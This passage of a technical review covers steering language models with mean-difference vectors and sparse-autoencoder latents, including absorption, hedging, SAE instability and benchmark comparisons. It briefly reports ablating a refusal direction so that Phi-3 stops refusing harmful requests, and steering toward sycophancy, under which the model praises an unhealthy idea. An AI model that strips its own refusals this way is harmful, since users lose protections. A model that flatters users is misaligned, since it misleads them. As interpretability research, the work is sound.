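The encoder row, like a probe, must instead measure one feature without responding to the others. In the example, the row for truth is (1, −0.75), because its dot product is 1 with the truth direction and 0 with the formality direction. Adding this row to an activation would lower formality by 0.6 units for each unit of truth it added. Adding the decoder direction (1, 0) instead would change only truth.

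*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) treats decoder directions as the features' representations because steering adds these directions to the residual stream. In Gemma-2-9B, adding the decoder direction of a layer-28 feature at earlier layers steered about as strongly as adding it at layer 28. We would expect this if the added vector stays in the stream until later layers use it.

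### Absorption

The regression argument assumes that each latent's value follows one feature. This assumption often fails in SAEs when one feature implies another. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) found that a latent for a general concept can be inactive on some examples because a more specific latent represents the concept instead.

A faithful SAE would represent the word "short" with two latents, one for the word and one for its first letter. But training favors using few latents, and because "short" always starts with S, the SAE can reconstruct the activation with only the "short" latent if that latent's decoder direction also contains the "starts with S" direction. The "starts with S" latent then doesn't activate on this word. In a toy model with four features, the SAE recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but showed this absorption when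 one occurred only together with another.

The same thing happened in a layer-3 SAE for Gemma-2-2B. One latent detected words starting with S fairly well, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short". The latent for "short" had about a fifth of the first latent's cosine similarity with a "starts with S" probe but was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the first-letter direction. Removing this contribution made the model worse at naming the first letter. Removing only the part orthogonal to the probe direction had no significant effect, so the absorbed part, which lies along the probe direction, was responsible.

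Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones.

Absorption leaves the sum D(z̄₊ − z̄₋) intact but distorts its terms. Suppose every text in both sets contains one word starting with S, and in half of the positive texts that word is "short". Write s for the "starts with S" direction and c for the direction specific to "short", and ignore the scaling of decoder directions to length 1. The first letter has no class gap, so Δ = 0.5c. The SAE, however, gives

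Δ = −0.5s + 0.5(c + s).

The "starts with S" latent gets a coefficient of −0.5 because it is inactive in half of the positive texts. Someone reading the labels would wrongly conclude that the vector suppresses words starting with S. Some negative coefficients in a decomposition may arise this way.

If the target is the general concept itself, its coefficient is too small. If only the positive texts contain words starting with S, and half of those texts contain "short", the general latent gets a coefficient of 0.5 when the true gap is 1. The missing half is spread over specific latents, whose labels don't mention the first letter.

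### Hedging

Widening an SAE makes absorption worse, but narrowing it causes a different problem, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call hedging in *Feature Hedging*. When an SAE has fewer latents than the activations have features, some features have no latent of their own. If one of these is correlated with a feature that does have a latent, the SAE can reduce its average error by mixing some of the missing feature into that latent.

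In the simplest test, an SAE with a single latent had to represent two orthogonal features. When the features were independent, the latent matched the first one exactly. When the second feature occurred only with the first, in 20% of the first's occurrences, the latent's cosine similarity with the second was about a quarter of its similarity with the first. When the second feature was less common with the first present than with it absent, the latent had a negative component along the second.

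To measure hedging in real SAEs, they added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and measured how much farther the old decoder directions moved along the new ones than along random directions. Such movement suggests that the old latents had contained part of the new features. The effect was largest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer and much smaller in wider ones, but still present at 65,536 latents, the largest size tested.

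Hedging affects Δ most when the researcher has removed a confound from the texts. Suppose agreement and politeness have orthogonal directions but usually occur together in the SAE's training data, so the latent labelled "agreement" points along agreement plus 0.25 politeness. The researcher balances politeness across the two sets, so the true Δ is 2 units of agreement. If the encoder uses the same mixed direction, the SAE reconstructs Δ as 1.88 units of agreement and 0.47 of politeness. The error term contains −0.47 units of politeness, so adding it to the reconstruction cancels the politeness. Keeping only the latent and discarding the error reintroduces the confound.

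A feature that no latent represents ends up in the error. The decoder bias may include the feature's average amount, as it did for independent features in the toy model, but subtracting the class means cancels the bias.

### A sycophancy vector taken apart

An experiment on Phi-3 Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, shows how uncertain the labels can be. The researchers built a sycophancy vector at layer 20 from multiple-choice answers that did or did not agree with the user. They decomposed it with gradient pursuit, which picks decoder directions one at a time and adjusts their coefficients to bring their weighted sum closer to the target vector. Gradient pursuit doesn't use the encoder, so the encoder's constants cannot distort the result.

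Three latents made up the reconstruction:

- **Latent 15036** was most active on answers, some of them incorrect. Its meaning was vaguer than "incorrect answer".
- **Latent 45142** was active on repeated phrases.
- **Latent 40352** was active in multiple-choice questions after an answer had been given.

None of these obviously represents sycophancy. The third seems to reflect the question format, and the first may have appeared because sycophantic answers are often wrong. Latent 45142 was also related to correctness. On MMLU questions, it was most active on the correct option 56.1% of the time, but this result did not hold on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

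The three-latent reconstruction steered less well than the original vector. When a user suggested eating candy at every meal, the unsteered model disagreed. With the original vector at a length of 100, it answered yes and praised the idea, and at 120 its text became incoherent. With the reconstruction at 100, one reply opened by agreeing and then called candy for every meal a bad idea. At 150, the model contradicted itself, though its text didn't turn into noise. In two Gemma models, the researchers found no small set of latents that reproduced the steering effect.

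A refusal vector from the same model gave a better result. The researchers removed this direction from the residual stream to stop the model refusing harmful requests. A version rebuilt from two latents worked at least as well as the original, without lowering the MMLU score. One of the two latents was particularly active on apologies. Encoding harmful and harmless prompts separately and subtracting the average latent values gave the same two latents the largest coefficients, so the two methods can agree when a few latents account for the behaviour. But the test used only 100 examples and one automatic judge, and results got worse with more or fewer latents.

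### How much of Δ is in the error?

The usual quality scores for an SAE don't measure how much of Δ is in the SAE's errors. One SAE that the Phi-3 researchers trained on Gemma 2 2B explained 77.6% of the variance in activations, which leaves 22.4% in the errors. The errors' share of Δ could be much smaller or larger than that, depending on whether they differ systematically between the classes.

Errors that vary at random mostly cancel in the average. In the earlier calculation, Δ had a length of 10 and the activations had a total variance of 4,096. If 22.4% of that variance is error, averaging over 500 texts per class leaves a random error with an expected squared length of about 3.7, compared with 100 for Δ. If the SAE has not learned a concept, the resulting error would point the same way in every positive text, and averaging would preserve it. The share to report is therefore ‖ē₊ − ē₋‖²/‖Δ‖²,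 and computing it takes no extra runs of the model.

*Beyond Interpretability* (2025) used SAEs to steer CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and its results suggest that reconstruction error matters for steering. Where the SAE rebuilt activations poorly, more of the steering direction was missing and steering was less reliable. SAEs trained on the target images improved accuracy on all six datasets, but a general-purpose SAE substantially reduced it on some, including an aircraft dataset. Steering only when the reconstruction was good avoided most of these losses.

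*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) adds decoder directions to the original activation instead of replacing it with the SAE's output, so reconstruction error doesn't alter the rest of the activation. The method still misses any part of Δ that the latents don't represent.

### Different SAEs give different parts

Two SAEs can split the same Δ differently even if they were trained on identical data. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random initial weights. They matched latents between the two SAEs and counted a match as shared if the encoder and decoder directions both had cosine similarities of at least 0.7. On one layer of Pythia 160M, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents per SAE, they shared 30%.

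Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in a typical one still had no match in any of the others. Wider SAEs overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. Some unmatched latents were easy to interpret, including one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. A latent's absence from a decomposition may therefore mean only that the SAE didn't learn it.

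The unmatched latents may matter less than you would expect from their number. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that latents that reappear across training runs carry most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict the next token. The unstable latents each had little effect and mostly responded to rare surface forms, but as a group they covered similar low-dimensional subspaces from run to run.

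Different SAEs can divide the same part of Δ in such a subspace differently among their latents. Suppose this part is (1, 1). An SAE with decoder directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives coefficients of 1 and 1. Another with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) gives 1.4 and 0.2, so one latent appears to account for nearly all of this part.

The small SAEs of Hiramatsu and colleagues also varied. With a second random seed, the unsafe vectors again contained hacking, explosives, trafficking and misinformation, but the number of usable latents and their exact meanings changed. Dictionary size had a larger effect. In Qwen2.5-7B at layer 13, raising it from 16 to 128 latents increased the number of distinct, interpretable parts from 7 to 33. The number of concepts found in Δ therefore depends partly on a setting the researcher chooses.

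Joshi and colleagues show that if a method recovers concept directions only as linear mixtures, steering with one learned vector can change every concept in the mixture. Separating the concepts requires pairs of texts that differ in a single concept. With enough such pairs for the target concept, a researcher could compute a clean mean difference directly and would not need the SAE.

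## Do sparse autoencoder features give better steering vectors?

With an SAE, researchers can steer without contrasting texts by finding a latent whose label matches the concept and adding its decoder direction to the activations. They also use latents to repair a mean difference Δ, by strengthening the parts that look relevant or removing those that don't. The repaired vectors usually steer better than Δ in the papers that propose them, while single decoder directions often steer worse. The size of these differences is uncertain because many of the tests are small and some change which concepts they include.

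### Adding one decoder direction

Let dⱼ be the decoder direction of latent j and zⱼ the latent's value at the current token. The simplest edit adds αdⱼ to the activation. A common alternative, clamping, encodes the activation, sets zⱼ to a chosen value c, decodes the result and adds back the reconstruction error. Every other term cancels, which leaves

h → h + (c − zⱼ)dⱼ.

Clamping therefore moves an activation less if it already contains some of the feature.

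Both edits rely on the latent's label, which usually describes the texts that activate the latent, not the effect of adding its direction. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) gives an example from Gemma-2-2B, a latent that is active on the name of a month after a day, as in "1st of January". Adding its decoder direction makes the model write the digits of years, presumably because a year often comes next.

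### Strengthening part of the mean difference

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, use latents to alter the activations from which they compute Δ. Their method, SDCV, scores each latent by

|z̄₊ − z̄₋| / (σ₊² + σ₋²),

where z̄ and σ² are the latent's mean and variance in each class. It multiplies the k highest-scoring latents by a factor m between 10 and 100, decodes the result and adds back the reconstruction error. Although the method's name refers to denoising, it removes no latents. Subtracting the new class means gives

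Δ′ = Δ + (m − 1) Σⱼ (z̄₊ⱼ − z̄₋ⱼ)dⱼ, with j running over the k chosen latents.

The original Δ is still there, but the chosen part is now m times as large and can dominate the direction.

The score is proportional to the weight a latent would get in a discriminant direction that ignores covariances. It also depends on the latent's units. A latent with a class gap of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 scores 5, while one with a gap of 10 and a standard deviation of 5 scores 0.2, even though the second separates the classes twice as well.

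On Llama-3.1-8B, Zhao and colleagues measured how much steering raised the share of answers that showed the target behaviour:

| Concept | Mean difference | With SDCV | Probe | Probe with SDCV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 18% | 24% | 10% | 22% |
| Corrigibility | 28% | 30% | 6% | 20% |
| Preference for immediate rewards | 12% | 18% | 14% | 18% |
| Amazon reviews | 38% | 44% | 18% | 22% |
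| Political speech | 20% | 36% | 12% | 22% |
| Twitter sentiment | −2% | 2% | −2% | 8% |

Zhao and colleagues report gains of 4 to 16 points, but the gain for corrigibility with the mean difference is 2 points. Each concept had 50 test prompts, so a gain of 2 points amounts to one more successful answer. The standard error for a success rate of 20% is almost 6 points. They also tried up to 35 combinations of k and m, and if they chose the best one on the same prompts, some of the gain is due to chance. The consistent direction of the results is better evidence than the size of any one gain.

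A more drastic approach discards Δ and builds a vector only from selected latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* tests several ways to select them and then adds latents with similar decoder directions, because an SAE often splits one concept among several latents. The table shows success rates when the class gap in average value determines the selection:

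| Vector | Llama-2-7B, sentiment | Llama-2-7B, less toxicity | Gemma-2-2B, sentiment | Gemma-2-2B, less toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38.2% | 62.8% | 38.5% | 62.5% |
| Mean difference | 45.0% | 67.9% | 42.5% | 70.8% |
| Selected latents | 59.7% | 80.8% | 46.9% | 73.8% |
| Selected latents and neighbours | 62.7% | 85.3% | 47.5% | 73.8% |

The advantage over Δ is large on Llama and small on Gemma. On a third task, which involves conflicts between knowledge sources, Δ did slightly better than either set of latents on Gemma (60.3% against 58.5% and 59.7%). The largest gain on sentiment came with a drop in fluency from 4.37 to 3.98.

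Ranking latents by their class gap doesn't find the best set. The researchers built 32 sets, each combining the top 50 latents with another 50 drawn at random from ranks 50 to 150, and some of these sets steered better than the top 100.

### Editing latents while the model runs

The methods so far produce a fixed vector. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering*, instead edit the latents of each activation as the model runs. Their method, SRE, works as follows:

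1. Encode the last token of each positive and negative prompt.
2. Put a latent in the positive set if it is active on at least one positive prompt and on no negative prompt. Build the negative set the other way round.
3. While the model runs, encode the current activation. Raise each latent in the positive set by a multiple of its average on the positive prompts, and set every latent in the negative set to zero.
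4. Decode the result and use it in place of the activation.

Setting a latent to zero changes nothing if the latent is already inactive, so SRE removes only what an activation contains. But the published formula does not add back the reconstruction error, so the edit also loses any part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

The selection rule would discard the truth latent from the earlier example, which averaged 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones, because that latent is active in both classes. It can also select irrelevant latents by chance. If a latent is active on 1% of prompts in each class, then with 50 prompts per class, the probability that it is active on at least one positive prompt but no negative ones is 0.395 × 0.605, or 24%. With 500 prompts per class, this falls to 0.7%.

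He and colleagues tested SRE on Gemma-2-2B-it with 200 prompts for each of three goals. The refusal rate on harmful requests was 94% without steering, 99% with the mean difference and 100% with SRE. A combined truthfulness score rose from 0.867 to 0.947 with the mean difference and 0.973 with SRE. SRE's gains over the mean difference are small, partly because the scores were already near their maximum. SRE had a clearer advantage in side effects. Grammar errors per hundred tokens rose from 0.78 to 1.18 with the mean difference, but only to 0.95 with SRE.

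### Choosing a vector by its effect

Chalnev and colleagues deal with misleading labels by measuring what a steering vector does to the text. They let the steered model write, run its text back through the model and encode the activations. Subtracting the average latent values of unsteered text gives a list of effects, y. They did this for 50,000 steering vectors and fitted a linear prediction of the effects of any vector v:

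ŷᵢ = Mᵢ·v + bᵢ, for each latent i.

To steer towards latent j, their method (SAE-TS) uses

s = Mⱼ/‖Mⱼ‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖, where Mb = Σᵢ bᵢMᵢ.

Moving along Mⱼ is the shortest way to raise the prediction for latent j, just as moving along w was the shortest way to raise the log-odds. It also changes the prediction for every other latent i by Mᵢ·Mⱼ. The entries of b are the effects the fit predicts for every vector, such as those of disturbing the model in general. Subtracting the second term counteracts these shared effects, but not side effects specific to the target.

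The researchers steered Gemma-2-2B towards nine topics as it continued the words "I think". A language model graded each text for topic and coherence, and the score was the product of the two grades, on a scale from 0 to 1. With each vector at its best strength, the average score was 0.36 for SAE-TS, 0.22 for the mean difference and 0.13 for the single decoder direction. The mean difference beat the decoder direction on seven topics. SAE-TS beat the mean difference on seven, nearly tied with it on conspiracies and did slightly worse on Christianity.

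Two topics, London and weddings, account for two thirds of SAE-TS's total gain over the mean difference. The mean difference scored only 0.05 on London and never made the model mention the city, even at high strengths, so its training prompts may have been poorly chosen. On the larger Gemma-2-9B, the mean difference sometimes scored higher than SAE-TS, but SAE-TS still had the higher average.

*Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (2025) uses the same linear predictors but targets several latents at once, which it selects by comparing desired and undesired examples. This suits concepts that an SAE splits across latents. Both methods need a separate predictor for each model and layer. When the second paper appeared, public predictors existed only for layer 12 of the two Gemma models.

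### Steering from fifty pairs

With few examples, the difference in a latent's activation between classes is noisy, so the latent's label may be a better guide to whether it belongs in the vector. *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses labels this way in a method called SAE-RSV. The method starts with a mean difference from 50 pairs and lists the latents that are more active on the positive texts. GPT-4o-mini then uses each latent's label to classify it as relevant or irrelevant to the behaviour. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, about 8 of 112 latents were classified as relevant on average.

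The method next searches the rest of the SAE for latents with labels similar to the relevant ones, which adds about 10 more. The final vector is

α₁Δ − α₂(noise vector) + α₃(useful vector).

The useful vector is the average decoder direction of the added latents. The noise vector is a weighted average of the rejected latents' decoder directions, with weights proportional to the latents' average values on the positive texts. These weights can make the method subtract too much. A latent that averages 10 on the positive texts and 9.9 on the negative ones contributes only 0.1 units to Δ, but it gets the same weight in the noise vector as one that averages 10 on the positive texts and 0 on the negative ones.

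| Vector | Average success over five behaviours |
|---|---|
| No steering | 37.6% |
| Mean difference | 45.6% |
| Mean difference minus noise vector | 49.2% |
| Mean difference plus useful vector | 52.8% |
| Full method | 56.4% |

Adding latents helped twice as much as removing them. On sycophancy, the method needed only 10 pairs to match the mean difference from 1,000 pairs, but its lead remained about as large when both used 1,000. If the method mainly removed sampling noise, its lead should have shrunk, because sampling noise decreases as the number of texts grows. More likely, the labels supply information about the behaviour that the multiple-choice texts lack.

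Tuning probably accounts for some of the gain. For corrigibility, the 25 reported combinations of α₂ and α₃ averaged 90.4%, compared with 86% for the mean difference and 88% without steering. The headline result is the 98% reached by the best combination.

### The AxBench comparison

*AxBench* (2025) compared steering methods on a much larger scale. It used instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and sets of 500 concepts taken from the labels of SAE latents. For each concept, the steered model responded to ten ordinary instructions, five for choosing the steering strength and five for the final score. A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

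The benchmark also tested how well each method detects whether a text contains the concept. The mean difference did best, and SAE latents were not competitive. This is consistent with Fisher's result that w is the best linear detector, because that result assumes Σ is known.

For steering, the scores on Gemma-2-9B were:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
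| LoReFT (trained edits to activations) | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning with small weight updates) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (a trained steering vector) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Mean difference | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE decoder direction | 0.191 | 0.140 |

Prompting performed best by a wide margin. A language model wrote a prompt telling Gemma to include the concept, a kind of request that instruction tuning prepares a model to follow. The decoder directions performed worst of these methods, even though the concepts were the latents' own labels, but at layer 31 the mean difference was only slightly better than the decoder directions.

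### Choosing latents by what they do to the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that AxBench tested many latents that could never have steered well. They multiply each latent's decoder direction by the model's output matrix and list the 20 tokens the direction favours most. The input score is the share of the latent's top activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, they strengthen the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure how much more likely the best-ranked token in the list becomes.

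Latents with high input scores are mainly in the first half of the network and those with high output scores are mainly in the last third. Few latents score high on both. One latent in Gemma-2-2B was active on the word "primary" but had an output score near zero, and steering with it at high strength made the model repeat "school". Steering with a hair latent that had an output score of 0.81 produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

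They then repeated the AxBench steering test and dropped latents with low output scores:

| Test of SAE latents on Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| New run, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| New run, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| New run, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

At layer 31, three quarters of the improvement over AxBench appeared before any filtering. Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable grader could explain this. But at layer 20, most of the improvement came with the filter.

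Because AxBench pairs each concept with one latent, filtering out a latent also removes its concept from the test. The remaining concepts may be easier for every method, but Arad and colleagues compare their filtered scores with AxBench's scores for other methods on the full set. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* shows how dropping concepts can inflate a score. With stricter quality requirements on AxBench, one method's gain over unsteered text appeared to rise from 96% to 119%, only because concepts that the method handled badly had dropped out. An output score helps predict whether a latent will work, but it doesn't supply a better latent for a concept that fails the filter.

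Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, blame weak steering results on the latents' labels. They matched latents in Gemma-2-9B with the tags that users give to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. A latent got the tag "baseball" if it was active on many tokens in posts with that tag and on few tokens elsewhere. They kept up to 50 matches per site and tuned the steering strength for each latent. On several sites, the decoder directions scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA result, but below prompting. Removing the output-score filter lowered the results only modestly.

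The concepts changed here too. Prompting scored higher on the Stack Exchange tags than on the original labels, which suggests that the tags are easier concepts. But the gap between latents and prompting on the concept rating nearly closed, which easier concepts alone would not necessarily cause. So wrong or vague labels probably explain part of the poor AxBench result. The grader also introduces errors. Jørgensen and Hansen found texts that fully matched the label but got a concept rating of 0.

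Even a well-labelled latent can be hard to steer with. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) selected latents that were more active on task texts than on neutral ones. In a 9-billion-parameter model, 2.7% of the selected latents at layer 20 and 46% at layer 36 did not reach the required effect at any tested strength.

### Newer results under AxBench scoring

The largest later gains came from training the steering vector by gradient descent, with or without an SAE. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, substantially narrowed the gap between steering and prompting on Gemma models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, trained one constant vector per layer and matched LoRA's average accuracy on 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks (74.6% against 74.5%). So adding constant vectors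 can achieve much more than the AxBench scores for Δ suggest, at least when the vectors are trained and added at every layer.

*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) helps separate the effect of optimisation from the effect of the SAE. Its method optimises SAE latent values to steer text towards the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks learning tasks from remembering to creating. The method did best on five levels under AxBench scoring. For "understand", the mean difference scored 0.752, optimisation without an SAE 0.907 and optimisation of SAE latents 0.950, so optimisation without an SAE achieved nearly four fifths of the gain over the mean difference on that level.

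The scoring may also favour narrow vectors. *MAxBench* (2026) adds a diversity rating, which is low if a method covers only a few examples of a broad concept. Chalnev and colleagues saw this narrowing at very high steering strengths, when their London vector produced only text about fashion shows and art exhibitions.

### How later layers respond to each direction

A benchmark score depends on labels, tuning and graders. A more direct test is to push an activation in some direction and measure how much the later layers change. Apollo Research, an AI safety lab, found that models hardly respond to small pushes, and that a smaller push is enough to start a response when it points toward another real activation than when it points in a random direction.

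*Finding features in Transformers* applied this test to mean differences. The researchers built Δ from thirty matched prompts per class for three contrasts: English and Mandarin, Python and Haskell, and male and female. They then rotated the last token's activation in new prompts towards Δ, keeping its length constant, and measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moved. In Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B, rotating towards Δ changed that layer's activation at much smaller angles than rotating towards SAE decoder directions or random ones. The SAE directions behaved much like the random ones, whether their latents were active on the prompt, active on the opposite class or chosen at random.

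The random directions were differences between activations of unrelated texts, so the result doesn't just reflect a tendency of Δ to point where activations vary most. But a strong response doesn't mean a direction is useful for steering. Δ for a language changes many things at once, while a single latent may represent a detail that should have little effect on later layers. A fairer comparison would use a weighted sum of latents that represents the same change of language. The experiment is evidence against treating any one decoder direction as a natural way to control the model, but it doesn't show that latents are meaningless or that their sums steer badly.

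A follow-up, *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, makes the SAE directions look better. It compares pushes along two single directions with pushes along mixtures of them, after rescaling each direction by its own sensitivity. The smallest pushes that produce a fixed response satisfy approximately

|x|ᵖ + |y|ᵖ = 1,

where x and y are the rescaled amounts of the two directions. If p = 2, the model responds to mixtures as readily as to the single directions. If p is larger, an even mixture has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as long, so the model favours the single directions.

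In Gemma-2-9B, the average p was 2.42 for mean differences, 2.28 for the decoder directions of the most active latents and about 2.03 for random directions. An even mixture must therefore be about 6% longer for mean differences and 4% longer for decoder directions. By this measure, the most active latents affect the model slightly differently from random directions. However, directions chosen to maximise p often didn't behave like features, so a high p is not enough to identify a feature.

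The SAE's sparsity may also matter. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* found that decoder directions from sparser SAEs had more influence on the model's output. However, Jørgensen and Hansen saw little difference in steering between sparse and less sparse SAEs.

### When an SAE is worth using

If a researcher has a few hundred well-matched pairs, Δ is the sensible first choice. It needs no SAE, has no reconstruction error and leaves only the strength and layer to tune. A more complicated vector is worth using only if it beats Δ on new prompts after equal tuning. If the goal is only to make a model mention a topic, prompting is a stronger baseline than either kind of vector.

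An SAE is more useful when there are few examples, because its labels can point to parts of a behaviour that the examples miss. It can also help when the texts contain a confound that the researcher can no longer balance. After encoding each text and finding the latents C that represent the confound, the researcher can subtract only their contribution:

Δ − Σⱼ (z̄₊ⱼ − z̄₋ⱼ)dⱼ, with j running over C.

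In the earlier example with Δ = 2t + f, an accurate SAE would give formality a gap of 1, so the subtraction would leave 2t, whereas orthogonalising removed too much. The formula changes nothing else in Δ, so it also keeps the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Absorption can still leave some of the confound in other latents, so the researcher should check that steering with the subtracted part alone changes formality and not truth.

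## Why does the mean difference steer some behaviours and prompts but not others?

Most of the steering scores so far are averages, which can hide many prompts that steering moves the wrong way. For some behaviours, the mean difference Δ has almost no effect even when it is computed from hundreds of well-matched pairs.

### Effects on individual prompts

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) used mean differences to steer Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a chat model's personality and attitudes. They measured steerability as the slope of the logit gap between the two answers as the steering strength rises, a measure they introduced and Braun later adopted. They computed this slope for each question and for the average across questions. A negative slope means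 that adding the vector favours the opposite of the intended answer.

Every behaviour had some questions with negative slopes, and for several behaviours nearly half the slopes were negative. Where steering worked poorly, the slopes often fell into two clusters, as with the preference for small immediate rewards.

The answer format explained part of this variation. Tan and colleagues assigned the letters A and B at random, but the corrigibility vector worked better when the intended answer was B, and a self-awareness vector worked better when it was A. Suppose a vector raises the gap by s because of the behaviour and also raises A relative to B by b. Its effect is then s + b on questions where A is the intended answer and s − b on the rest. If b is larger than s, steering fails on half the questions even though the average effect is positive. But for some behaviours, the answer format explained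 little of the variation.

Behaviours that were more steerable in one of the two models tended to be more steerable in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability depends mostly on the dataset. The questions could be the cause, or both models could have learned similar representations of the behaviours.

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the property of the data that affects whether steering works. They used 36 of these behaviours, building each vector from 250 pairs and testing it on 500 new prompts with Llama 2-7B-Chat. They measured how much steering at α = 1 changed the logit gap for each prompt. The gap moved the wrong way on about a third of all prompts, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

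If a vector had no systematic effect, we would expect 50% of prompts to move the wrong way. If the effects follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, the share that move the wrong way is Φ(−m/s). A share of one third corresponds to a mean effect of 0.43 standard deviations, and a share of 3% to a mean effect of 1.9 standard deviations. For the six most steerable behaviours, the average gap rose by 2.1 to 3.2 logits, depending on the kind of training prompt, and 10% to 23% of prompts moved the wrong way. For the six least steerable, around half of prompts moved the wrong way, and the average change was negative for some kinds of training prompt.

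Braun's thesis, published in February 2026, extends this work by showing that changing the kind of training prompt hardly changed which behaviours were steerable, with correlations above 0.8 between many prompt types. But the correlations across individual prompts varied much more, and some were negative. One vector may therefore steer a prompt the wrong way while another vector for the same behaviour steers it correctly.

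### When the pairs disagree

Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better when the pairs' activation differences pointed in similar directions. They measured this directional agreement as the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and Δ. Across the 36 behaviours, those with higher agreement tended to have larger average effects and fewer prompts on which steering had the opposite of its intended effect. These rank correlations were statistically significant.

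To see what agreement measures, scale each pair's difference to length 1, call the results u₁ to uₙ, and let ū be their average. Then

‖ū‖² = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢ·uⱼ = 1/n + (1 − 1/n)c,

where c is the average cosine between the differences of two distinct pairs. The 1/n comes from the n terms in which a vector meets itself. As n grows, the squared length of the average approaches c, so a short average means that the pairs point in different directions and largely cancel.

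The average cosine between the individual uᵢ and ū is exactly ‖ū‖, or about √c. An average of 0.5 therefore means that the directions from two typical pairs have a cosine of only about 0.25. Small samples also inflate the average. Even when the directions are unrelated (c = 0), it is 1/√n, which is 0.32 for 10 pairs and 0.06 for 250.

The lengths in Braun's thesis show how much the pair differences cancel when averaged. For the most steerable behaviours, a typical pair difference was about twice as long as Δ, and for the least steerable it was more than four times as long. If all the differences within a behaviour had the same length, the average cosine between a pair difference and Δ would be about 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and less than 0.25 for the least steerable. The relative spread of the lengths was similar for all behaviours, so the problem seems to be inconsistent direction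 rather than inconsistent length.

Low agreement among the differences does not prove that Δ is a bad vector. Suppose each difference equals b + L or b − L, where b represents the behaviour, L represents the answer letter, and the letters are balanced. If L is orthogonal to b and three times as long, the average cosine between the differences and Δ is only 1/√10, or about 0.32, even though Δ is exactly b. High agreement does not guarantee good steering either. Adding an instruction to the training prompts made the differences agree much more closely but did not improve steering. Agreement is therefore more useful for comparing behaviours in one prompt format than for choosing between formats.

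### Separation as a predictor

Braun and colleagues' second predictor is the discriminability index d′ along Δ. The activations formed two distinct groups along Δ for steerable behaviours but overlapped for the others. Like agreement, d′ correlated significantly with the average effect and the share of prompts steered correctly.

Agreement and d′ can give different results because only agreement uses the pairing. If the questions cover many subjects, and the subjects move activations along Δ, each class spreads out and d′ falls. Both members of a pair share a subject, so the subject does not change the difference between them.

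*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* repeats the comparison on six newer models and 38 datasets of multiple-choice questions about personality, truthfulness and safety. In place of d′ it uses a signal-to-noise ratio,

‖Δ‖² / (trace Σ₊ + trace Σ₋),

which counts the spread in every direction and not just along Δ. The table shows correlations with steerability over all combinations of dataset and layer. The last two columns cover only the 26 personality datasets.

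| Model | Signal-to-noise | Agreement | Signal-to-noise, personality | Squared length of Δ alone, personality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.70 | −0.03 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.12 |

Pooled over the models, the correlation for signal-to-noise was 0.74 after controlling for either the dataset or the layer. The ratio can therefore help a researcher both choose a layer for one behaviour and compare behaviours.

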